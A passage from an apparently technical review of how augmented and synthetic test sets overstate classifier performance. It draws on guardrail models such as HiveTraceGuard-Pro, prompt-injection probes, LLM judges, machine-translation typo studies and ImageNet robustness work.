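The scan results are more reassuring for the altered requests behind the augmented F1 of 0.852. In the team's two Russian development sets, the scan found three exact matches, all two-word greetings. A more sensitive search of the set containing the altered requests found eleven more items, all stock greetings or filler text. This set also includes every seed in its clean form, so the scan should have caught any seed that appeared unaltered in the training data. It could still have missed seeds that appeared there only in altered or translated form.

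Removing the overlap had little effect on most scores. When the team removed only the exact copies from Aegis-2.0, F1 stayed at 0.823, so the model apparently did about as well on unfamiliar requests as on those it had seen. The fall on S-Eval is harder to interpret because the team removed an entire type of attack, which contained all the overlap and which the model caught 99.6% of the time. Recall would have fallen even if that type was easy to catch for some reason other than the overlap.

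We learn almost nothing by removing items from the Russian injection set. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed only four of the 4,417 attacks, so recall will stay near 0.999 whichever of the others the team removes. The English translation of the same attacks is a more useful comparison. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's recall there was 0.88, or about 530 misses, while YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, another company's guardrail model, had almost equal recall in Russian (0.909) and English (0.90). HiveTraceGuard-Pro's gap could come partly from training on more Russian than English and partly from prior exposure to the attacks. Oblakov and colleagues say that the 0.999 should not count as an independent estimate of generalisation.

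### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

The audit also covered the test portion of WildGuardMix, a public collection of labelled requests and replies. Removing overlapping items changed the model's score by less than 0.005, but Oblakov and colleagues don't treat the result as an independent check because they had trained the model on another portion of the collection. Texts from one dataset tend to share a format, writing style and labelling habits, even if no two are alike.

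In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this matters for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Each classifier is a linear probe on a language model's activations. The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. About 47% of the prompts are malicious, and the full set includes jailbreaks, harmful requests and instructions hidden in emails, as well as harmless prompts and ordinary office mail.

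The usual way to evaluate such a classifier is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four, so every dataset appears on both sides. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher instead holds out a whole dataset. With datasets D₁, …, D_K, the score for Dᵢ is

LODOᵢ = score on Dᵢ of a classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ.

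Fomin merged two very similar datasets, which left 17 rounds of training, and computed one AUC from the predictions of all the rounds.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four models look equally good in cross-validation, but their held-out scores differ clearly. The official test sets, which six of the datasets include, don't reveal the problem either. The Llama classifier had an AUC of 0.997 on them.

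One likely cause is that a classifier can predict a prompt's label by recognising which dataset it came from. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. All the office emails, for example, are benign, so a classifier that recognises the layout of an email can label them correctly without having learned anything about attacks. By Fomin's counts, a rule that gave every prompt its dataset's more common label would be right about 90% of the time and have an F1 of about 0.88.

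The dataset is also easy to recognise. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. Its accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. With the raw activations, which the classifiers in the table used, its accuracy was 89.1%.

The classifier's use of a prompt's source as a stand-in for its label can't be the whole explanation, because gaps also appear in datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. About half the prompts in the jayavibhav dataset are malicious, so knowing that a prompt came from it doesn't help to label the prompt. Accuracy still fell from 94.5% on the dataset's official test set to 69.1% when the classifier had trained only on other datasets. The average gap across five mixed datasets was 12.5 points. The classifier must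 have learned ways of telling attacks from harmless prompts that work within one dataset but not in others. Some datasets are less distinctive, and accuracy on SafeGuard fell by only 1.2 points.

Part of the drop may have other causes. A held-out dataset can contain a kind of attack that none of the others include, so the classifier has neither relevant training nor a shortcut. The combined AUC also mixes scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and if their scales differ, the combined AUC will be lower than their individual AUCs would suggest. Fomin doesn't claim to have proved that shortcuts cause the gap. Disabling 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. The information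 that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. Seven standard methods for reducing dependence on the dataset, including removing those 16 directions, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

The held-out score can also be too high if the training data includes a similar dataset, just as it can when one of several similar transforms is held out. For example, the AdvBench and HarmBench datasets both consist of direct harmful requests. Average accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin held out one at a time and 44.6% when the classifier trained on neither. Also, 10.5% of the prompts, all benign, were exact duplicates across datasets, so some held-out prompts were also in the training data.

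An augmented test usually draws its seeds from the same datasets as the training set, so its score includes whatever advantage the classifier gets from recognising those datasets. Using new seeds from the same datasets, or new transforms, doesn't remove this advantage. For example, if a shop trains a classifier on its customer mail, a new complaint with a new kind of misspelling still comes from that mail. To measure the advantage, a developer could hold each dataset out of training in turn, along with every altered copy of its texts.

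HiveTraceGuard-Pro also ranks higher when the comparison includes its developers' own test sets. It came third of 35 guardrail models in the team's overall ranking, which covers 19 groups of benchmarks, and fifth without the three internal groups. The team had used those internal sets during development, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of shared sources.

### How a generator's habits reach the score

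If the same language model writes or paraphrases both the training and the test texts, the classifier may learn that model's typical phrasing and score higher on the test than it would on human writing.

Classifiers do pick up such habits. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to tell from a classifier's behaviour whether language models wrote some of its training data. They trained classifiers for sentiment, news topics and spam, some on human text alone and others on text written wholly or partly by language models. They expected the second group to be more confident about model-written text and less confident about human text. An auditor can use this difference by sending a classifier 200 texts and comparing a simple measure, such as its average confidence in the correct labels, with a threshold. The method identified the kind of training data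 correctly 87% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues did not set out to measure inflated test scores, but the same difference would raise F1 on model-written tests wherever extra confidence turns a wrong answer into a right one.

A related problem arises when a language model does the grading. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged pairs of students against each other. If WR(i, j) is the share of comparisons that student i wins when its rival's teacher j is the judge, and WR(i, i) is the share it wins when its own teacher judges, the bias for student i is

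(WR(i, i) − A) / A, where A is the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j).

The "preference leakage score" is the average of this bias across the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is, the score is 20%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. It was −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias doesn't appear with every pair.

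The judge and the teacher don't have to be the same model. Li and colleagues varied how closely they were related, again with students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

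The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. In a follow-up test, when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that much of the bias came from style.

These are preferences between chatbot answers. Most augmented F1 scores don't involve such a judge, since the labels come from the seed texts. The risk is greater when a language model labels the test rows or decides which ones to keep. The bias was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, so it would probably affect judgments about offensiveness or safety more than judgments about topic.

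### Whether model-written tests are easier

A model-written test can overstate performance even if the classifier has never trained on the generator's text. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA, which tests understanding of negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. After several rounds of improving the prompts, one of the researchers judged 73% of the new CondaQA questions and 89% of the new DROP questions to be valid. Sixteen language researchers then compared human and generated material without knowing which was which, and often preferred the generated version because it followed the instructions more closely.

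For the final comparison, the team kept a generated question only if one of its members judged it valid and at least two of three people gave the same answer to it. The CondaQA columns show accuracy, and the DROP columns show F1 computed on the words of each answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
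| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by 17 to 24 points on DROP. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions but did not gain more than the other models, so the questions seem easier in general, not only for the model that wrote them. Gill and colleagues suggest that people write more varied and creative questions, and that their own step-by-step prompts may have made the questions more valid but also simpler. Discarding questions on which annotators disagreed may also have removed some hard ones.

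The five models rank in the same order on both versions of DROP, but on CondaQA, GPT-4o moves from last place to first. With only five models and small sets of questions, these results provide little evidence about how often a generated test would pick the wrong model.

Search engines show a similar pattern. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) studied a test collection with 82 search queries. People wrote 51 of them, GPT-4 wrote 18 and T5, an older model, wrote 13. Both people and GPT-4 judged how relevant the retrieved passages were. Search systems tended to score higher on the synthetic queries. They also scored an estimated 0.207 higher on NDCG when GPT-4 was the judge. NDCG measures, from 0 to 1, how well a system puts relevant passages near the top.

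GPT-4's preference for systems built on GPT models was much smaller. It added 0.032 to their scores on a second measure of ranking quality, and its effect on NDCG was too small to distinguish from zero. The system rankings from synthetic and human judgments agreed moderately to strongly. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the bias matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons between systems, but caution that their evidence comes from a single collection.

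Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, found closer agreement in a larger comparison. They took 100 passages from each of 12 question-answering datasets and had language models write new questions about them. The rank correlation between models' scores on the human-written and generated multiple-choice questions averaged 0.91 across the datasets. The correlation between accuracies was lower, at 0.74, and models scored slightly higher on the generated questions.

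However, for 11 of the 12 datasets in this comparison, a language model had reworded the human-written questions to make sense without the passage, and had added wrong answers where a multiple-choice format needed them. This could have made the two tests more alike. The models also differed widely in size, which makes them easier to rank consistently than the five that Gill and colleagues compared.

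Synthetic changes to real material may make better tests than wholly generated material. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models detect contradictions between the documents they are given. The questions came from real business users, but natural contradictions were rare, so the researchers added artificial ones. Across 309 cases and 13 models, they report that the artificial contradictions were as difficult as the natural ones on their main measures. An augmentation pipeline that edits real seeds is closer to this design than to a test that a language model writes from scratch.

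None of these comparisons deliberately trained the tested models on text from the generator that wrote the test. They can show that a generated test ranks independently built models much as a human-written test would, but they don't cover the case where a developer uses one language model to write both the training and the test paraphrases. In that case, the developer's classifier has an advantage that its competitors lack.

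## Synthetic noise compared with real errors and real shifts

A test can use new transforms, new seeds and a new text generator and still contain only changes made by a program. Developers usually want to know how a classifier will handle naturally occurring changes, such as customers' misspellings.

Real changes can affect an input's form or its content. Form changes when a customer misspells "kettle" or a shaky hand blurs a photograph. Content changes when the shop starts selling phones or attracts teenagers who complain in slang. Most transforms imitate only changes of form. Every example in Q_T is an altered seed from P, so if none of the shop's old mail is about phones, none of the altered copies will be either.

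Synthetic tests can predict how a model handles real changes in form if the transforms resemble those changes, but they are much less reliable for changes in content.

### Human misspellings in machine translation

Some of the clearest evidence on misspellings comes from machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained systems to translate French, German and Czech talks into English. They collected real misspellings from sources such as Wikipedia's edit history and essays by language learners, and listed them by word. A program then replaced each word in the talks that had a listed misspelling with one chosen at random. This changed about 41% of the words in the French test.

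They scored the translations with BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with a human one. Let p_n be the share of n-word sequences in the machine's translation that also occur in the human one. Then

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4),

where B is 1 unless the machine's translation is shorter than the human one, in which case B is lower. Suppose the human translation is "the kettle leaks on the table" and the machine's is "the kettle leaks on a table". Five of the six words match, as do three of the five pairs, two of the four triples and one of the three four-word sequences, so BLEU is 54. One wrong word costs a lot in a short sentence, and researchers therefore compute BLEU over a whole test set.

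The table shows some of the French results. "Scrambled" means that a program put all the letters of each word in random order.

| Training text | Clean test | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swapped letters | 39.0 | 42.6 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 10.6 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Scrambled, keyboard typos | 39.2 | 38.9 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
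| Human errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambled, keyboard typos, human errors | 37.0 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on keyboard typos raised BLEU on keyboard typos from 8.3 to 38.9, close to the score on clean text. On human errors, the same system scored 16.9, slightly below the 17.4 scored by the system trained only on clean text. A developer who tested only on keyboard typos would have thought the spelling problem was nearly solved.

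The system trained on clean text did better on human errors than on either kind of synthetic noise in the table, partly because the keyboard transform changed a letter in every word, while the human errors affected only two words in five. A synthetic score can therefore underestimate robustness to human errors before a model trains on the transform and greatly overestimate it afterwards.

The system trained on human errors scored 36.0 on them, but this result is partly circular because the training and test errors came from the same list of misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge that some replacements occur in both.

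The researchers examined about 40 of the German errors by hand to find out why synthetic training had helped so little. About 34% spelled the word as it sounds, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left out a letter, such as "Babysiter". The synthetic noise moved or replaced letters but never removed one, and it ignored pronunciation.

### Adding deletions and insertions

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, replied that a better mixture of synthetic noise does help. Their program left 60% of the training words alone and gave each word a 10% chance of a deleted letter, an inserted letter, a substituted letter or a swap. They used human errors only for testing. These are the German results:

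| Words with a human error | Trained on clean text | Trained with synthetic noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |

At the highest error rate, synthetic training recovered half of the BLEU lost to the misspellings. It also raised the score from 11.5 to 19.4 in French, but only from 16.6 to 18.9 in Czech.

The researchers then varied the mixture. Training on deletions alone raised the German score from 12.5 to 17.4, while training on substitutions alone lowered it slightly, to 12.0. Removing deletions from the full mixture lowered the score from 23.3 to 15.0, while removing swaps hardly changed it.

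The two studies are therefore compatible. Belinkov and Bisk trained on swaps, scrambles and substitutions, while Karpukhin and colleagues got most of their improvement from deletions and insertions, which the earlier study had left out. The studies also used different networks and amounts of noise, but the choice of transforms still mattered in the mixture experiment, which held those constant. As with image corruptions, training on a synthetic change helps with a real one if the two are similar. The same should apply to testing, so a score on text with swapped letters is weak evidence of how a model handles text from people who leave letters out.

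The gain also depends on how common the errors are. Synthetic training added 10.9 points when 39.4% of the words had errors but only 0.2 when 2.4% did, and most writers' error rates are presumably closer to the lower figure. Even this "natural" test is partly synthetic, because people made the errors but a program set how many to insert and where.

Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their systems on Reddit posts without adding errors. Training on synthetic noise had no clear effect, changing BLEU from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French. They call this finding preliminary and offer a plausible explanation. The posts don't contain especially many misspellings, but they differ from the training text in their new words and names, borrowed terms, unusual grammar, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique". Training on randomly deleted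 letters does not prepare a system for any of these.

### Typos and current language models

Current language models are far more capable than these translation systems, and some newer typo generators are also more realistic. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) introduces MulTypo, which generates typos based on each language's keyboard layout. These typos lowered the performance of both small and large models, and putting more worked examples in the prompt did not help.

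Text with typos based on a realistic keyboard layout can still be unrealistic as a whole. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) applies MulTypo to benchmark questions, some of which a program had first rewritten in the style of people who speak English as a second language. It uses three levels of typos and describes the highest as a severe stress test that may remove information needed for the answer. The paper states that none of these inputs are meant to represent what users naturally write.

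Developers can check a list of transforms against a record of real errors. In Korean, letters combine into syllable blocks, so a typo can break a block apart. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of synthetic typo with 729,755 real errors from keyboard and voice input. These account for 96.2% of the real errors, and the kinds that break up blocks make up 16.8% of the keyboard typos. Belinkov and Bisk's transforms would have done badly on such a check because they don't produce omissions or sound-based spellings, which made up two thirds of the German errors the two researchers examined.

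A record of real errors can supply the proportion of each kind of error, as well as the kinds to cover. The developer can use these proportions as the weights w_i in the formula for Q_T instead of weighting every kind equally.

Researchers can also insert real misspellings, as the translation studies did. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) tests groups of language models on math problems with three kinds of noise: randomly inserted punctuation, keyboard typos chosen to cause mistakes, and misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. This lets researchers compare synthetic and human errors on the same questions. However, a program still decides where the human errors go, which was also a limitation of the earlier tests.

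The way people enter text also determines which errors they make. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most studies of typos focus on English. Japanese and Chinese users usually type the sound of a word, which software converts into characters, so a slip can produce a different, correctly written word.

Dictation causes other errors. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) describes how transcription software drops underscores from dictated code and replaces technical terms with similar-sounding words. Some AI transcription tools also rewrite what the user said. If many of the shop's customers dictate their complaints, a test made of keyboard typos will miss most of the errors in its mail.

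### New photographs and effective robustness

Researchers can compare synthetic and real changes more systematically with images, because hundreds of trained image classifiers are publicly available. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 classifiers that recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested the classifiers under 213 conditions, including synthetic corruptions and several sets of unaltered photographs, such as ImageNetV2, which was made by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure.

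A classifier that is more accurate on the standard test also tends to be more accurate on new photographs, whether or not it was trained to be robust. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 0.80 on the standard test to 0.75 on new photographs, and another that falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second model is more accurate on the new photographs, even though it loses 14 points and the first loses five.

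Their measure of "effective robustness" separates the two effects. They took 78 standard models with no special robustness training and plotted accuracy on new photographs against accuracy on the standard test. After rescaling each accuracy x to log(x / (1 − x)), they fitted a straight line. This line gives β(x), the accuracy on new photographs that one would expect from a standard model with accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

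ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the new photographs. If the line predicted 0.70 for the first model in the example and 0.80 for the second, their effective robustness would be +0.05 and −0.04.

On ImageNetV2, the line fitted the standard models almost perfectly. Among the models with robustness training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For adversarial attacks, it was −0.05.

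Most robustness training gave little or no protection on the new photographs. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but even the best such model only reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Some corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted performance on new photographs better than others. Models trained on those corruptions still had no substantial effective robustness on the new photographs, so training on a corruption may not help even if it predicts performance well.

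High effective robustness isn't enough to make a model useful, because its accuracy may be lower everywhere. On one test for mistakes in neighbouring video frames, models trained on adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 networks among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 without this training. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison "relative robustness" and recommend looking for gains in both effective and relative robustness.

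### Why the image studies disagree

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, found much higher correlations when they compared 21 models on synthetic corruptions and on five sets of natural images, including ImageNetV2. They tested ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and sets of corruptions they built themselves. ImageNet-P is a benchmark related to ImageNet-C that measures how often predictions change between slightly different versions of an image.

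| Study | Synthetic test | Natural images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Corruptions | ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
| Taori and colleagues | Adversarial attacks | ImageNetV2 | −0.05 |
| Laugros and colleagues | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P | ImageNetV2 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Laugros and colleagues | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P | Mean of five sets | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Laugros and colleagues | 18 varied corruptions | Mean of five sets | 0.75 |

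The ImageNetV2 results differ so much mainly because the studies measured different things. For the natural images and most of the corruptions, Laugros and colleagues used the fall in accuracy from the standard test, while Taori and colleagues first subtracted what standard accuracy predicted. Models that are better overall may lose less accuracy on both corrupted and new photographs, which would produce a correlation even if robustness to one kind of change did not improve robustness to the other. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that the models' standard accuracies were comparable, but the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a far larger network trained on extra data, so general ability probably accounts for part of the correlation. With only 21 models, the correlation is also imprecise.

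The higher correlations are useful to a developer who just wants to choose the model that will lose the least accuracy, whatever the reason. The lower correlations matter more to a developer who has trained a model on synthetic changes and wants to know whether that training will help with real ones. Augmented F1 doesn't subtract the effect of clean performance, so it is closer to the measure that gave the higher correlations.

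Laugros and colleagues also showed how to choose corruptions that better predict performance on natural images. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, colour distortions and lighting changes, according to whether training on one corruption protected a model against the others. Random sets of six corruptions had a mean correlation of 0.67 with the natural images when they came from two categories and 0.72 when they came from all six. Tripling the size of the sets raised the correlation to 0.75. Among sets of 12, it fell from 0.74 when the categories were evenly represented to 0.68 when they were most uneven. Adding a first colour distortion to a test that already has four kinds of blur is therefore likely to help more than adding a fifth blur.

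Whether synthetic augmentation helps also depends on the type of natural change. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) disputes earlier claims that it doesn't help with real shifts. The paper introduces ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Augmentation lowered a network's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, but did little to help recognise shop fronts in photographs from a different country.

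Taori and colleagues also found that the same augmentation method gave substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-R, at 11.2 points. Paintings and sculptures change an object's texture and style, which augmentation can partly imitate, whereas photographs from another country can show different signs, buildings and goods. Simulated blur closely imitates a real change of form, and it predicts how models rank on photographs with real blur.

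The recent paper *A Guide to Robust Generalization* still relies on this evidence, citing both the low and the high correlations. It suggests that using 23 kinds of synthetic change makes its results more relevant to real changes, though it acknowledges that a gap remains. But 12 of the 23 are adversarial attacks, which Laugros and colleagues deliberately left out and for which Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation with ImageNetV2.

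### HiveTraceGuard-Pro on outside benchmarks

For guardrail models, changes of content include new kinds of harm, new topics and new styles of conversation. Oblakov and colleagues compared HiveTraceGuard-Pro with four other guardrail models on ten public benchmarks. It had the best score on three, including a recall of 95.2% on Russian requests and 91.7% on English ones from Aya Red-teaming, a collection of harmful prompts. It came last on two, including SimpleSafetyTests, an English set of only harmful requests, where it caught 91% and all four competitors caught 99%.

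The model also wrongly flagged some other harmless requests more often than the altered Russian ones. Its FPR was 0.132 on the altered requests, but 0.356 on XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, and 0.367 on a set of English requests from PolyGuard. The median FPRs of the 35 models in the comparison were 0.100 and 0.089 on these two sets, so the sets were not hard for every model.

The team's results for 15 guardrail models also allow a rough check of whether augmented F1 predicts performance on real messages. Across the models, F1 on the altered Russian requests correlates at about 0.45 with F1 on ToxicChat, a dataset of messages that real users sent to a chatbot. For example, Llama-Guard-4-12B and YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-0.6B both scored 0.78 on the altered requests, but 0.26 and 0.53 respectively on ToxicChat.

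F1 on the clean Russian requests has a correlation of about 0.78 with ToxicChat scores, higher than for F1 on the altered requests. That advantage depends on three Llama Guard models that score low on both the clean requests and ToxicChat. Without them, the correlations are about 0.51 for altered requests and 0.30 for clean ones. ToxicChat also differs from the Russian tests in language and prevalence, so we can't tell from these figures which test predicts better. But they show that a guardrail model's augmented F1 in one language only loosely predicts how it handles real messages in another.

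### The reserved set

The team also held out one Russian test set and used it only once, after the model was final. It contains 156 dialogues, each with a request meant to get around a chatbot's rules and a reply labelled harmful or safe. The team didn't alter any of the texts.

The model missed 14 of these 156 requests (9.0%), similar to the 11.4% of harmful requests it missed in the development set, clean and altered together. Since all 156 are attacks, they can't be used to measure false alarms.

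The replies told a different story, as this comparison with two development sets shows:

| Replies | Harmful | Safe | FNR | FPR | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, development | 61 | 884 | 0.180 | 0.043 | 0.671 | 0.121 |
| English, development | 394 | 419 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.802 | 0.653 |
| Russian, reserved | 85 | 71 | 0.224 | 0.563 | 0.691 | 0.705 |

The model flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies in the reserved set, a false positive rate 13 times as high as on the Russian development replies. Its F1 was still slightly higher on the reserved set, because harmful replies make up 54% of that set and only 6.5% of the development set. A program that flagged every reply would have had a higher F1 on the reserved set than the model did.

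Oblakov and colleagues suggest that the style of the replies caused the false alarms. In these replies, a chatbot stays in character during a role-play that a user set up as an attack, but writes nothing harmful. The model classified each reply without the request that led to it. It flagged 22 of 40 safe refusals and 18 of 31 safe replies that went along with the role-play.

With only 71 safe replies, the true FPR for text of this kind could plausibly be between 0.45 and 0.67, but even 0.45 is far above the development results. The team wrote the reserved set itself, so a test by outsiders might reveal other weaknesses. The team could not have detected the high FPR from the augmented F1 of 0.852, because it had applied its transforms only to requests. Applying them to replies would not have helped, since spelling changes do not turn ordinary replies into role-play.

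### More synthetic training data for a small guardrail model

More synthetic training data doesn't reliably improve results on existing benchmarks either. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter guardrail model at Apple. They used language models to generate up to a million extra requests, half of them safe and half unsafe. A fifth of the million were paraphrases, and the rest were new. The table shows F1 on four benchmarks.

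| Synthetic examples added | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.632 | 0.492 | 0.846 | 0.829 |
| 100,000 | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.859 | 0.776 |
| 200,000 | 0.650 | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.813 |
| 500,000 | 0.661 | 0.560 | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.647 | 0.554 | 0.881 | 0.855 |

F1 on ToxicChat rose by almost 0.10 with the first 100,000 examples, then declined as the team added more. On WildGuard, it fell at first and passed its starting point only with the full million examples. The HarmBench score rose throughout, but HarmBench contains only unsafe requests, so the gain reflects only recall, which rose from about 73% to 79%. A model that flagged more requests of every kind, safe or unsafe, would show the same improvement.

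The team reports one score per setting, so some of the smaller changes may be chance variation between training runs. The benchmarks are also not fully independent of the training data, because the team lists all four as sources for both training and testing, and some of the seeds came from ToxicChat and WildGuard.

Resemblance to real examples seems to have mattered more than the number of synthetic ones. In a separate experiment, Ilin and colleagues kept only the synthetic ToxicChat examples whose internal representations in a language model were close to those of real examples with the same label. F1 on ToxicChat was 0.77 with this smaller set, compared with 0.55 for the unfiltered million. The filter needed a small set of real ToxicChat messages, so a developer couldn't use it for a new group of users without first having some of their messages.

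## Average error compared with worst-case error

Augmented F1 pools the errors from all transforms, so it doesn't show how those errors are spread across the seed messages. A classifier may fail on a few messages however they are written, or on many messages when each is written in one particular way. Both can give the same average, but the second is much more useful to someone trying to get a message past a filter.

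### Three ways to combine transforms

Suppose a test applies k transforms to each of n seeds. Let c_ij be 1 if the classifier gives the correct label to seed j after transform i, and 0 if it doesn't. A developer can summarise the results in three ways:

- Mean accuracy is the share of all altered examples that the classifier gets right: A_mean = (1 / nk) · Σ_i Σ_j c_ij.
- Worst-transform accuracy is its accuracy on the transform it handles least well: A_worst = min over i of (1/n) · Σ_j c_ij.
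- All-transform accuracy is the share of seeds it gets right under every transform: A_all = (1/n) · Σ_j (min over i of c_ij).

A_worst is never higher than A_mean, and A_all is never higher than A_worst, because a seed that passes every transform also passes the hardest one. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives formulas equivalent to A_mean and A_all for testing software agents under noisy instructions, changed screen layouts or unreliable tools.

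Suppose each of eight transforms causes errors on 100 of 1,000 seeds. A_mean and A_worst are both 90%, but A_all, the share of seeds that pass all eight transforms, depends on which seeds fail. It is 90% if the same 100 fail every time and 20% if each transform causes errors on a different 100. If the failures are independent, it is about 0.9⁸, or 43%.

| Seeds that fail | A_mean | A_worst | A_all |
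|---|---|---|---|
| The same ones each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Independent each time | 90% | 90% | 43% |
| Different ones each time | 90% | 90% | 20% |

Real classifiers probably fall between the first two rows, since a message that is hard to classify in one form tends to be hard in others. The average alone isn't enough to determine where a given classifier falls between them.

When error rates differ across transforms, the share of seeds that fail at least once is at least the highest rate and at most the sum of the rates. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's FNR on its eight test transforms ranges from 0.046 to 0.307, and the rates sum to 0.986. Between 31% and 99% of the harmful requests therefore get past the model in at least one form. If the misses were independent, the share would be about 66%. An augmented F1 of 0.852 is compatible with any value in this range.

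A_all also falls as the list of transforms grows. With the same independent 10% error rate, it would be 43% for eight transforms and 19% for 16, although the classifier is no worse. Wrong labels lower A_all in the same way. If a random 2% of altered examples are mislabeled, about 15% of seeds will have at least one mislabeled version among their eight, so a perfect classifier would have an A_all of about 85%.

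Developers can compute a strict F1 by counting a positive seed as caught only if the classifier flags every version of it, and a negative seed as cleared only if it flags none. In the example with independent errors, if 40% of the seeds are positive, ordinary F1 is 0.88 and strict F1 is 0.38. A rule that flags everything scores 0.57 on both measures, because its answer never changes. Developers therefore need to compare strict F1, like ordinary F1, with the score from flagging everything.

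### Worst-case scores on fixed lists

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark known as HELM, scored robustness by the worst case for each example. The researchers altered test questions with mild, natural changes, such as different capitalisation and common misspellings. A model got credit for a question only if it answered every version correctly, including the original. They left out attacks that adapt to each model, because those would have needed too many queries for a benchmark of that size.

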